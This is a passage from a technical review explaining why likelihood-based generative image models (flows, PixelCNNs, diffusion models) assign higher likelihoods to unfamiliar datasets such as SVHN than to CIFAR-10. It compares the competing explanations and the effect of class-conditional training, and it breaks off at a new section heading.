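average of log p_θ over P − average of log p_θ over Q = [H(Q) − H(P)] + [KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ)]

The left-hand side is positive when the model ranks the datasets correctly on average. H is the entropy, here the average number of nats needed to describe an image with the best possible model for its distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra nats needed when using p_θ instead, and it is never negative.

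A well-trained model has a small KL(P‖p_θ) and usually a larger KL(Q‖p_θ), because it was not trained on data from Q. The second bracket therefore usually favours the familiar images. The first bracket works against the detector whenever the unfamiliar images take fewer bits to describe than the familiar ones, and it can outweigh the second.

The 2018 scores allow a rough estimate of both effects, with each model's BPD on its own test data standing in for the entropy:

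- CIFAR-10 costs 3.464 BPD and SVHN costs 2.057, so house numbers start with an advantage of 1.407 BPD, or 2,996 nats.
- The CIFAR-10 model scores SVHN at 2.389 BPD, which is 0.332 BPD, or 707 nats, worse than the model trained on SVHN. This is the penalty for being unfamiliar.

Subtracting the penalty from the advantage leaves the observed gap of 2,289 nats. On FashionMNIST–MNIST, the digits have an advantage of about 920 nats and a penalty of about 310 nats.

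When the training data is SVHN, both brackets favour SVHN images. The SVHN model would prefer CIFAR-10 only if it scored CIFAR-10 below 2.057 BPD. The lowest CIFAR-10 score in the comparison by Li and colleagues is 2.35 BPD, from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so a model trained only on SVHN is very unlikely to score below 2.057.

### Newer models

The paradox still appears on CIFAR-10–SVHN in work from 2025 and 2026. Kim and Yoon trained Glow and ResFlow, a 2019 flow made of invertible residual networks, on all four datasets. The table shows AUROCs for plain likelihood, alongside those from 2018.

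| Source | Model | CIFAR-10–SVHN | SVHN–CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST–MNIST | MNIST–FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | 0.075 | – | – | – |
| Choi and colleagues | VAE | – | – | 0.423 | 1.000 |
| Kim and Yoon | Glow | 0.081 | 0.992 | 0.736 | 1.000 |
| Kim and Yoon | ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.979 |

The evidence for a reversal on FashionMNIST–MNIST is less consistent. Both of Kim and Yoon's models ranked this pair in the right order more often than not, although an AUROC of 0.736 is poor for datasets that people can tell apart at a glance. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times, so their data differed from the data used in 2018, but they did not test whether this caused the change. A reversal on this pair seems to depend on the model and on how the images are prepared, whereas on CIFAR-10–SVHN it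 has appeared in every family of pixel-level model discussed here.

Diffusion models fit CIFAR-10 much better than Glow does, but the problem remains. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and calculated likelihoods with the probability flow, a deterministic version of the denoising process. Like a normalizing flow, it can be run in both directions, so it gives an estimate of the likelihood itself rather than just a lower bound. The histograms again show higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

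Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, found the same with a diffusion model of images and labels together. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a fourth channel filled with a number for the class. At test time, a separate classifier supplied the label, and SVHN images generally scored higher than CIFAR-10 images. They then drew each value in the label channel at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities, which fills the channel with noise when the classifier is unsure. With this change, SVHN images no longer generally scored higher, but the two sets of scores still overlapped.

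Li and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their best diffusion model reached an AUROC of 0.74 on CIFAR-10–SVHN, but they scored images by how far the likelihood was from its usual value in either direction, so the result does not show how plain likelihood would have performed. For earlier models, they list AUROCs of 0.24 for Glow and 0.32 for PixelCNN++, which are milder reversals than those in the table.

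Lu and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR-10–SVHN result with Glow and looked for a similar pattern within CIFAR-10. They ranked its test images by likelihood under several models, including PixelCNN++, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. These three models gave higher likelihoods to smooth, simple images than to busy ones. The rank correlation between likelihood and how small an image became under JPEG compression was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT.

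This preference persisted when they retrained Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT on only the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihoods, which were mostly complex. The new rankings of the test images correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 1.00. The large number of simple images in the full training set therefore does not by itself explain why the models favour them.

Adding a little noise to the SVHN images undoes the reversal on CIFAR-10–SVHN. Kim and Yoon found that Glow's AUROC approached 1 once the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise exceeded about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. Lu and colleagues saw noisy SVHN images fall below CIFAR-10 in likelihood at an even lower noise level, apparently 0.0064. (They give this number as the variance, but the change they report in SVHN's pixel variance, from 0.05023 to 0.05027,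 fits a standard deviation of that size.) This is not a usable remedy, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs are unfamiliar. But the digits remain easy to read at this noise level, so the change in ranking cannot come from a change in what the images show.

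## Why an unfamiliar image can receive a higher likelihood

Researchers have offered at least seven explanations for the likelihood paradox. A full explanation has to account for the main experimental results: several families of model trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, models trained on SVHN rank the two datasets correctly, constant images get the highest likelihoods, and adding a little noise undoes the reversal. It also has to explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers, although it gives them higher likelihoods than its own training images.

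### Lower variance around a similar mean

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for an explanation in the mean and variance of the pixel values. They approximate log p near a point x₀ with a second-order Taylor expansion:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaging this over the OOD distribution q and over the training distribution p*, then subtracting, cancels log p(x₀). If both distributions have mean x₀, the gradient term vanishes too, which leaves

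average over q − average over p* ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If log p curves downwards at x₀, as it does at a peak, the distribution with less variance gets the higher average log-likelihood.

The formula becomes concrete for the constant-volume Glow, whose volume term is the same for every image and so has no curvature. Only the Gaussian log-density of z remains, and its second derivative is −1/σ², where σ² is the Gaussian's variance. With diagonal covariance matrices, the result depends only on the variance of each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, these sums are 49.6 for SVHN against 61.9 for CIFAR-10 in the first channel, 52.7 against 59.2 in the second, and 53.6 against 68.1 in the third. Inserting them gives

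SVHN average − CIFAR-10 average ≈ (1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Each α depends on the weights that mix the colour channels. Since α² cannot be negative, SVHN receives the higher likelihood whatever weights the model has learned.

This explanation fits several of the experiments. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the gap, while averaging five models or stopping training early does not, because the sign does not depend on the weights. A constant grey image has no variance, so it should receive a high likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of test images by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose.

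The derivation gives the direction of the gap but not its size, and it rests on strong assumptions. The means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 brightness levels at a single position. The expansion holds near x₀, but real images lie far from it. The formula leaves out the networks that compute the shifts in each coupling layer, and the diagonal covariances omit the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. The derivation also does not cover an ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image.

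Lu and colleagues' noise experiment suggests that pixel variance is not the main cause in an ordinary Glow. The noise reversed the likelihood ranking, yet it closed less than half a percent of the difference in average pixel variance between SVHN (about 0.050 after the noise) and CIFAR-10 (about 0.062, from the channel sums above).

### Simple images are cheap to encode

A higher likelihood means a shorter code, and almost any compressor can encode smooth images in few bits because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) collects supporting evidence from earlier work, which found that likelihoods correlate strongly with the size of an image's PNG file, the number of black pixels in MNIST and FashionMNIST images, and the size and smoothness of the background.

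The background affects an image's log-likelihood, which sums contributions from the whole image. Suppose a background pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode and an object pixel takes 5 bits. A digit image with 20% object pixels then averages 1.08 BPD, while a coat image with 50% averages 2.55 BPD. The digit image receives the higher likelihood even though the model predicts strokes no better than cloth.

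Simplicity explains the noise experiments well. In Kim and Yoon's test, the reversal had vanished once the noise exceeded a standard deviation of about 2.56 brightness levels. Gaussian noise of that size has an entropy of log₂(2.56 × √(2πe)), or about 3.4 bits per value, which no model can reduce. A noisy house number must therefore need at least about 3.4 BPD on average, close to the 3.46 BPD that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 photographs. Even a small penalty for being unfamiliar is then enough to give the noisy house number a lower likelihood than the photographs.

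But simplicity doesn't explain why a network trained only on animals and vehicles encodes house numbers nearly as well as a network trained on them. By the earlier estimate, unfamiliarity lowers the log-likelihood of house numbers by only 707 nats. A model could in principle give them a density of zero, which would make the penalty infinite.

### What flows learn about images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the small penalty to the design of the model. They show that maximum-likelihood training does not determine the density of unfamiliar images. For any bounded density and any finite set of images outside the training set, there is a second density that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the others. The construction takes probability from regions away from the training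 images and concentrates it in tiny balls around the unfamiliar ones. Since both densities have the same training likelihood, the architecture and the training procedure determine which kind of solution a network reaches.

In flows such as Glow, the coupling layers favour solutions that predict pixels from other pixels. If x_a is the half of the values that a layer leaves unchanged and x_b the half that it transforms, the layer applies

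x_b → (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

The sum of the s values is the layer's volume term, so training favours large s. But large scales push the output away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers log p(z), unless x_b + t(x_a) is near zero because −t(x_a) accurately predicts x_b. An image therefore gets a high likelihood whenever the layers can predict its hidden half from its visible half, whatever the image shows.

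A calculation for a single layer shows how much accurate prediction raises the likelihood. If the prediction error for one value is e, that value contributes s − ½e²exp(2s) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This contribution is largest when s = −ln|e|, where it equals −ln|e| − ½. Halving the error therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A layer that transforms half of a 32 × 32 colour image changes 1,536 values, so halving all of their errors would add 1,065 nats, almost half the log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

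Kirichenko and colleagues inspected these predictions in RealNVP, the flow that Glow builds on. The usual mask hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden pixels in MNIST digits about as well as it predicted those in clothing images. Its scales were largest on backgrounds and other patches of a single colour.

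Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with masks that hide the whole top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing cannot predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. They call this mechanism "coupling layer co-adaptation", and it works on any structured image.

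If these two mechanisms cause the paradox, blocking them should weaken it. One test used a mask that makes information pass through several layers before it can help predict the region it came from. FashionMNIST then received a higher average likelihood than MNIST, although CelebA faces still scored slightly below SVHN. Another test added a narrow bottleneck to the prediction networks. This lowered MNIST's likelihood below FashionMNIST's, which stayed the same. The bottleneck also narrowed the gap between CelebA and SVHN but did not close it.

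In both standard pairs, the unmodified flows tended to assign higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. On FashionMNIST–MNIST, the AUROC was 0.108 for RealNVP and 0.133 for Glow, far below the 0.736 that Kim and Yoon obtained with Glow on enlarged copies of the images.

Flows can distinguish the datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. But this training did not generalize to other data. A flow trained to lower the likelihood of CelebA still gave SVHN likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10.

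### Features that all natural images share

Schirrmeister and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing likelihoods across models. They measured how far each pixel differs from the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and fitted a histogram to these differences. Summing the log-probabilities over an image gives a crude score that contains no information about objects. The rank correlation between this score and Glow's likelihood exceeded 0.83, whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images. Likelihoods from small Glow models that processed only 8 × 8 patches correlated even more strongly with those of the full model, at above 0.95.

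They also separated content from texture with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves with amplitudes and phases. Combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another produces a picture that looks like the second image. But the picture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the first image's likelihood and below 0.05 with the second's.

Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images rank images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. Glow ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10 whichever of the two it was trained on. The AUROC of 0.983 that Schirrmeister and colleagues report with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one may therefore reflect the simplicity of house numbers more than their familiarity. Likelihoods barely separate datasets that are about equally simple. Glow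 trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.517 against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes.

Glow represents objects, but this information contributes little to the total likelihood. The network outputs z in three groups, and the last group passes through the most layers. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the last group between a photograph and an image of a house number and ran the flow backwards, the objects in the pictures were swapped too. Across models trained on different datasets, the likelihood contributions of this last group had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

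The architecture affects which images receive higher likelihoods. Replacing Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers raised the AUROC on FashionMNIST–MNIST from 0.15 to 0.81, although the fully connected version modelled FashionMNIST much less well, at 4.8 BPD against 2.9 for the convolutional one.

These experiments strongly support the coupling-layer explanation for flows. The support is weaker for other models, because PixelCNNs, VAEs and diffusion models have no coupling layers but also assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones, so it probably has a similar bias toward local structure. The coupling-layer analysis gives no reason to expect the same bias in a VAE or a diffusion model.

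### High density where no samples fall

High likelihood does not by itself mean that a model will generate an image. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shows why. Its log-density at a point z is

log p(z) = −(3072 / 2) ln 2π − ‖z‖² / 2

The log-density is about −2,823 nats at the centre, where ‖z‖ is zero. The average of ‖z‖² over samples is 3,072, so a typical sample has a log-density of about −4,359 nats. The centre is 1,536 nats higher than that, while the log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

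Samples almost never land near the centre. The density there is high, but the region has very little volume, because the volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. Nearly all the probability lies close to a sphere of radius √3072, or about 55, and the chance that a sample falls within half that radius is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

The typical set formalises this idea. It contains the points whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. In high dimensions, it holds nearly all the probability but excludes the peak. Choi and colleagues were among the first to apply it to the paradox. On this view, SVHN images may have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs and still fall outside its typical set.

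In the Gaussian example, a small change in standard deviation is also enough to reverse the ranking. If the OOD inputs follow the same Gaussian with a standard deviation 5% smaller, their log-densities average 150 nats higher, and the AUROC is about 0.002. Only the variance differs here, so the variance and typical-set explanations overlap.

In a constant-volume Glow, a higher likelihood can come only from a higher log p(z), so SVHN images must on average lie closer to the centre of the latent Gaussian than CIFAR-10 images do. In an ordinary Glow, SVHN's log p(z) is slightly lower, which places its images slightly farther out, so closeness to the centre does not explain their higher likelihood.

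### Errors that likelihood training hardly penalises

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to the models. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a house number. The true density of a house number would then be zero, and any positive density a model assigned to it would be an estimation error.

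They argue against typical sets partly because no detector can be perfect if the supports of the two distributions overlap. They also show that a wrong model can detect out-of-distribution images better than the true one. In their test, a pretrained Glow served as the true distribution, and they drew 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fitted the samples less well (3.67 BPD against 3.45) but separated them from CelebA faces slightly better (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96).

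The remaining objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For 100 independent draws that each give a one with probability 0.75, the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 ones. It excludes the sequence of 100 ones, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any single sequence with exactly 75. Swapping one typical sequence for the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so neither size nor probability is a reason for a detector to reject the all-ones sequence rather than the one it replaced.

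The objections about overlap are weaker than the one about arbitrariness. Perfect detection is impossible when the supports overlap, but the unavoidable error can be negligible. A wrong model sometimes detects OOD data better than the correct one, but this is a familiar consequence of ranking by density when the OOD data is not uniform.

Zhang and colleagues' own explanation starts with the point that even a small model error can give unfamiliar items a higher likelihood. Suppose the true distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million familiar items, and a model moves 1% of that probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each familiar item then has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each unfamiliar item has a higher probability of 10⁻⁶. The average log-likelihood of familiar items drops by only 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar items, moving 0.01% is enough, and the drop is 0.0001 nats.

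For images, the numbers are far more extreme. Suppose a model draws from an excellent model of CIFAR-10 with probability 1 − ε and from an excellent model of SVHN with probability ε. Its log-likelihood for a house number is then at most −ln ε nats below the SVHN model's. The observed penalty of 707 nats corresponds to an ε of e⁻⁷⁰⁷, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. A real Glow is not such a mixture, but the calculation shows that a model could give house numbers their observed likelihoods and never generate one in practice. Including the SVHN component would lower the log-likelihood of photographs by about 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats, which is too little to measure on any test set.

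Maximum-likelihood training also makes such errors more likely. It penalises a model without limit for giving zero density to real training data, but only slightly for spreading a little probability elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of MNIST while raising that of FashionMNIST, and confirmed that a better solution exists. The average AUROC over five training runs rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats.

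Estimation error alone does not explain which unfamiliar images receive too much probability. It could also lead a model to assign static a higher likelihood than house numbers, which no tested model does. The explanation must therefore include the architecture's tendency to assign higher likelihoods to locally predictable images.

### Why no detector works against every distribution

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about the OOD data. Their theorem covers any score φ(x) computed from a single input, even one based on perfect knowledge of the training distribution P. It requires only that, over some range of scores that P produces with positive probability, different inputs share the same score. There is then an OOD distribution Q, different from P, for which the detector rejects the same share of inputs from Q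 as from P at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The proof builds Q in two steps:

1. Keep the distribution of scores the same as under P.
2. Among inputs that share a score, shift probability from some of them to others.

Q now differs from P, but the scores of its samples have the same distribution, so no threshold on φ can separate the two.

In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, for example, a sample's density depends only on its distance from the origin. Moving every sample onto a diagonal line without changing that distance produces an OOD distribution that looks entirely different but has exactly the same distribution of densities. Neither the likelihood nor a typicality score can detect the change, because both depend only on the density.

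The theorem also applies to scores from discriminative classifiers. It rules out a universal fix, but it does not explain the paradox that likelihoods do much worse than chance on specific datasets. It is consistent with the earlier result that density ranking is optimal for uniform OOD inputs, because uniformity is the kind of assumption that the theorem requires.

### Density depends on the coordinates

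Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihoods could fail even without estimation error. An invertible change of variables z = f(x) loses no information about an input, so it should not affect whether the input counts as unusual. But it does change the density:

p(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

If a variable x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, its density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.4 at x = 0.2, so the second point looks more unusual. Changing the variable to z = x³ gives a density of 2/(3x), which is 0.74 at the first point and 3.33 at the second. The order reverses even though each value of z corresponds to exactly one value of x. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any point.

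Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost total. For a strictly positive density on a convex region, and any continuous positive score s(x) bounded away from zero, some invertible map makes the new density of every point equal to s(x). It needs to alter only the last coordinate:

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

The derivative of z_D with respect to x_D is p/s, so the transformed density is p divided by p/s, which equals s. A second theorem shows that in two or more dimensions, for any familiar point and any outlier, some invertible map exchanges their densities without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that a flow's latent distribution is a standard Gaussian therefore does not determine which images belong near its centre.

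They illustrate the problem with a picture in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of near-black. (They give the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities they derive require 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones and spread over 1,000 times the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so even a perfect density model would flag only the dark grey pixels.

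The ratio r(x) of the OOD density to the in-distribution density is the same in any coordinates because the volume factor cancels, whereas ranking by p(x) alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates.

The coordinate argument shows that failure is possible, but it does not explain why pixel values should favour smooth images. As Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, it also does not apply directly to whole-number pixel values, because relabelling a finite set of images leaves their probabilities unchanged. PixelCNN assigns such images probabilities rather than densities and still ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

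### Images with few directions of variation

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a region of high density can hold almost no probability. Natural images occupy thin, curved surfaces within pixel space. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of directions in which it can change while staying on its surface. Simple images have fewer such directions, so the region around them can be extremely thin.

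Their example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one has standard deviations σ, σ and ε, with ε much smaller than σ, so it resembles a flat disc. The unfamiliar one has standard deviations ε, σ and ε, so it resembles a needle. If the needle has a small weight δ, the ratio of the two peak densities is

needle / disc = δ / (1 − δ) × σ / ε

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the needle's peak density is about ten times the disc's, yet only one sample in 1,000 comes from the needle. Each additional missing dimension multiplies the density ratio by σ/ε. If the unfamiliar data has 100 fewer directions than the familiar data and σ/ε is only 10, a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on the unfamiliar data is enough to make the densities equal.

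This explanation accounts for the effect of swapping the datasets. Unfamiliar data that varies in more directions than the training data fills a larger volume. If the model assigned high density throughout that volume, the total probability there would be large, and the model would generate such images. The explanation also fits the noise experiments, because noise adds variation in every direction.

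Kamkari and colleagues estimated the dimension from trained models. For a flow, they counted the directions in which a small change in z noticeably changes the image. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods and lower dimensions than clothing, as the explanation requires. Rejecting images with a low estimated dimension, as well as those with a low likelihood, raised the flow's AUROC on CIFAR-10–SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936. This result depends on using the training data to set the threshold for a noticeable change. With a fixed threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the AUROC was 0.730.

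Geometry explains how a model can assign high density but low probability to the region around house-number images, but not why a model trained on photographs learns a sharp density peak there. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues point to the low-level preferences that Kirichenko's and Schirrmeister's teams identified. For diffusion models, they consider the cause an open question.

### Where the explanations conflict

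Several of these explanations account for different observations and can all be true. Local prediction can explain why a flow assigns the probability it places outside its training distribution to house numbers instead of static. Simplicity and low dimension can explain why a small amount of this probability is enough to give house numbers such high likelihoods, and why the flow doesn't generate them when sampled.

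The two sides disagree about the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. The typical-set explanation allows this distribution to have a high density at SVHN's house numbers, while Zhang and colleagues assume the density there is zero. If they are right, the coordinate argument does not work for this pair, because a change of variables cannot move a point into the support. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues call their assumption of disjoint supports untestable, so the disagreement cannot be settled from the images.

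Samples from the model itself offer a cleaner test of whether poor fit causes the reversal, because the model's density is by definition correct for them. Kamkari and colleagues found that generated images almost always received lower likelihoods than both real training images and OOD images, even for models trained on MNIST, which rank real datasets correctly. They take this as evidence against poor fit, since the reversal persists when the model describes the "familiar" data perfectly. The result does not entirely refute Zhang and colleagues, because a model that has misplaced some density also describes its own samples perfectly.

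The finding may also depend on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the larger pretrained Glow, generated images scored higher than CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.96. Kamkari and colleagues list the same comparison among their reversals, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and a cropped version of CelebA.

Better models have not resolved the question either. Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10–SVHN, almost the same as their flow model's. If misplaced probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁷ is enough to cause the reversal, a model could be very close to the true distribution by every ordinary measure and still assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

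A synthetic image distribution with a known density would be more informative, because researchers could compare the true density of each OOD image with the likelihood that a trained model assigns. If simple images outside the support received high likelihoods, estimation error would be the cause. The typical-set explanation would hold for that distribution if simple images inside the support had high true densities but almost never appeared among samples. Training convolutional and fully connected models on the same samples would show how much of any error comes from the architecture.

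## What class labels add to a pixel-level likelihood

Most of the models that showed the likelihood paradox were trained on images alone. A generative classifier is also trained on class labels, and fitting ten densities, one per class, might assign less probability to house numbers than fitting a single density to all the images. The ln K bound does not rule this out, because it compares two scores from the same model, and training with labels could produce a different model. To remove the paradox on CIFAR-10–SVHN, training with labels would have to change the likelihoods by thousands of nats.

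### What a label is worth

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, argue that maximum-likelihood training gives a model almost no reason to learn the classes. The loss for one labelled image splits into three terms:

−log p(x|y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x) + log p(y)

The negative log-likelihood of an image given its label is the sum of three terms: the negative log-likelihood of the image without its label, the classification loss, and a constant that depends only on how common the class is. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the labels gives each class a probability of 0.1, so its classification loss is ln 10 nats, or 3.3 bits. A perfect classifier has zero loss, so learning the classes saves at most 3.3 bits per image. An average CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,600 bits at 3.46 BPD, and a model could save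 as much by predicting each pixel value 0.001 bits better.

A confident mistake can lower an image's log-likelihood by much more than 3.3 bits. Suppose a model is almost certain of every prediction and gives the true class a probability of one in a million whenever it is wrong. Each error then lowers the log-likelihood by 13.8 nats (about 20 bits), so a model that misclassifies one image in six does no better on average than one that ignores the labels. Fetaya and colleagues use this argument to explain why several earlier teams had found that conditioning on the class left likelihoods unchanged or made them slightly worse.

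Even a very confident classification leaves little trace in the likelihood. For the correct class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough that its log p(x|y) exceeds that of every other class by

ln K + ln((1 − δ)/δ)

For ten classes and 99.999% confidence, this is 2.3 + 11.5, or about 14 nats. The paper gives "about 6", which matches base-10 logarithms. On a CIFAR-10 image, 14 nats is less than 0.007 BPD, so a model can classify a photograph as a cat with near certainty even though the photograph's BPD is almost the same under the dog class.

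### Accuracy at the expense of density

Fetaya and colleagues used three schemes to train a version of Glow with one latent Gaussian per class. The base scheme maximises log p(x|y) alone. The reweighted scheme divides the likelihood term by the number of input values D and adds an unscaled classification loss, which raises the relative weight of classification about 3,000-fold on CIFAR-10. The split scheme reserves a few latent dimensions for the class and applies the extra classification loss only to those dimensions.

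| Training scheme | MNIST accuracy | MNIST BPD | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 BPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

They padded the images with extra channels of noise, so the BPD values are only roughly comparable with those of other papers.

On CIFAR-10, reweighting raised accuracy by 26 percentage points but worsened the density by 0.07 BPD, or about 149 nats, which is roughly 65 times the most that a label can add to the log-likelihood. The trade-off was even less favourable for PixelCNN++, whose accuracy rose from 25.5% to 85.8% while its BPD worsened from 3.05 to 3.34, a loss of about 617 nats. This conflict comes from the limits of the networks and their training. Probability theory does not require it, since the true densities would also give the best possible classifier.

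### Wrong labels and blended images

A cat should be an outlier under a density for dogs. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by computing the likelihood of each test image under its correct class and under the most likely wrong class. The two histograms were so similar that no threshold could have separated the wrong labels from the correct ones.

Their CIFAR-10 threshold shows roughly how widely likelihoods vary between images. They set it at 4 BPD, and 21.4% of real test images scored worse. The log-likelihoods of those images were therefore about 980 nats or more below the average, so a difference of 14 nats between two classes is very small compared with the spread between images. If a detector had one threshold per class, each would apply nearly the same test to the image.

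They also blended pairs of images from different classes:

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend passes from one image to the other, and in the middle it shows a double exposure that belongs to neither class. The test used only pairs whose original images the model had classified correctly and accepted, and it scored each pair at 100 values of α. The entire path stayed above the threshold for only 0.5% of the 1,487 MNIST pairs. It did so for all 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs, even though the CIFAR-10 threshold rejected a fifth of real photographs. The CIFAR-10 blends also had slightly higher likelihoods on average than the originals.

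Pixel-level likelihoods tend to be higher for simple images, which probably explains much of this. Averaging two unrelated images roughly halves their pixel variance, so a blend of two photographs is smoother than either one. Blending two digits instead produces half-bright strokes, which rarely occur in MNIST.

Fetaya and colleagues also found that inputs altered to fool a generative classifier can pass its density threshold, and they proved that even a nearly perfect model is not guaranteed to detect them.

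### Digits on photographic backgrounds

They attribute the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 to how much of an image depends on its class. Knowing that an image shows a 7 lets you predict most of its pixels fairly well, but knowing that it shows a cat leaves the pose, fur and background open. The label provides at most 3.3 bits of information on either dataset, which is about 0.3% of the bits needed to encode an MNIST digit and 0.03% of those needed for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The datasets therefore differ mainly in how much detail is unrelated to the class.

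MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in colour, content and difficulty. To isolate the effect of unrelated detail, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey versions of random CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits remained as they were, so the same pixels still determined the correct label. Blurring the backgrounds controlled how much detail they added:

| Dataset | Accuracy | BPD |
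|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black background | 99% | 1.10 |
| Strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model classified the digits almost as well as before, but its likelihoods no longer fell when two images were blended. Poor classification therefore cannot be the cause of the failure on CIFAR-10. The background contributes most of the likelihood. Blending two backgrounds makes them smoother, which raises the likelihood, and this increase can outweigh the decrease from an impossible digit in the foreground.

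This is strong evidence about blends of two training classes, but a house number is a different kind of input. Other researchers tested class labels on the standard dataset pairs.

### Placing the classes far apart

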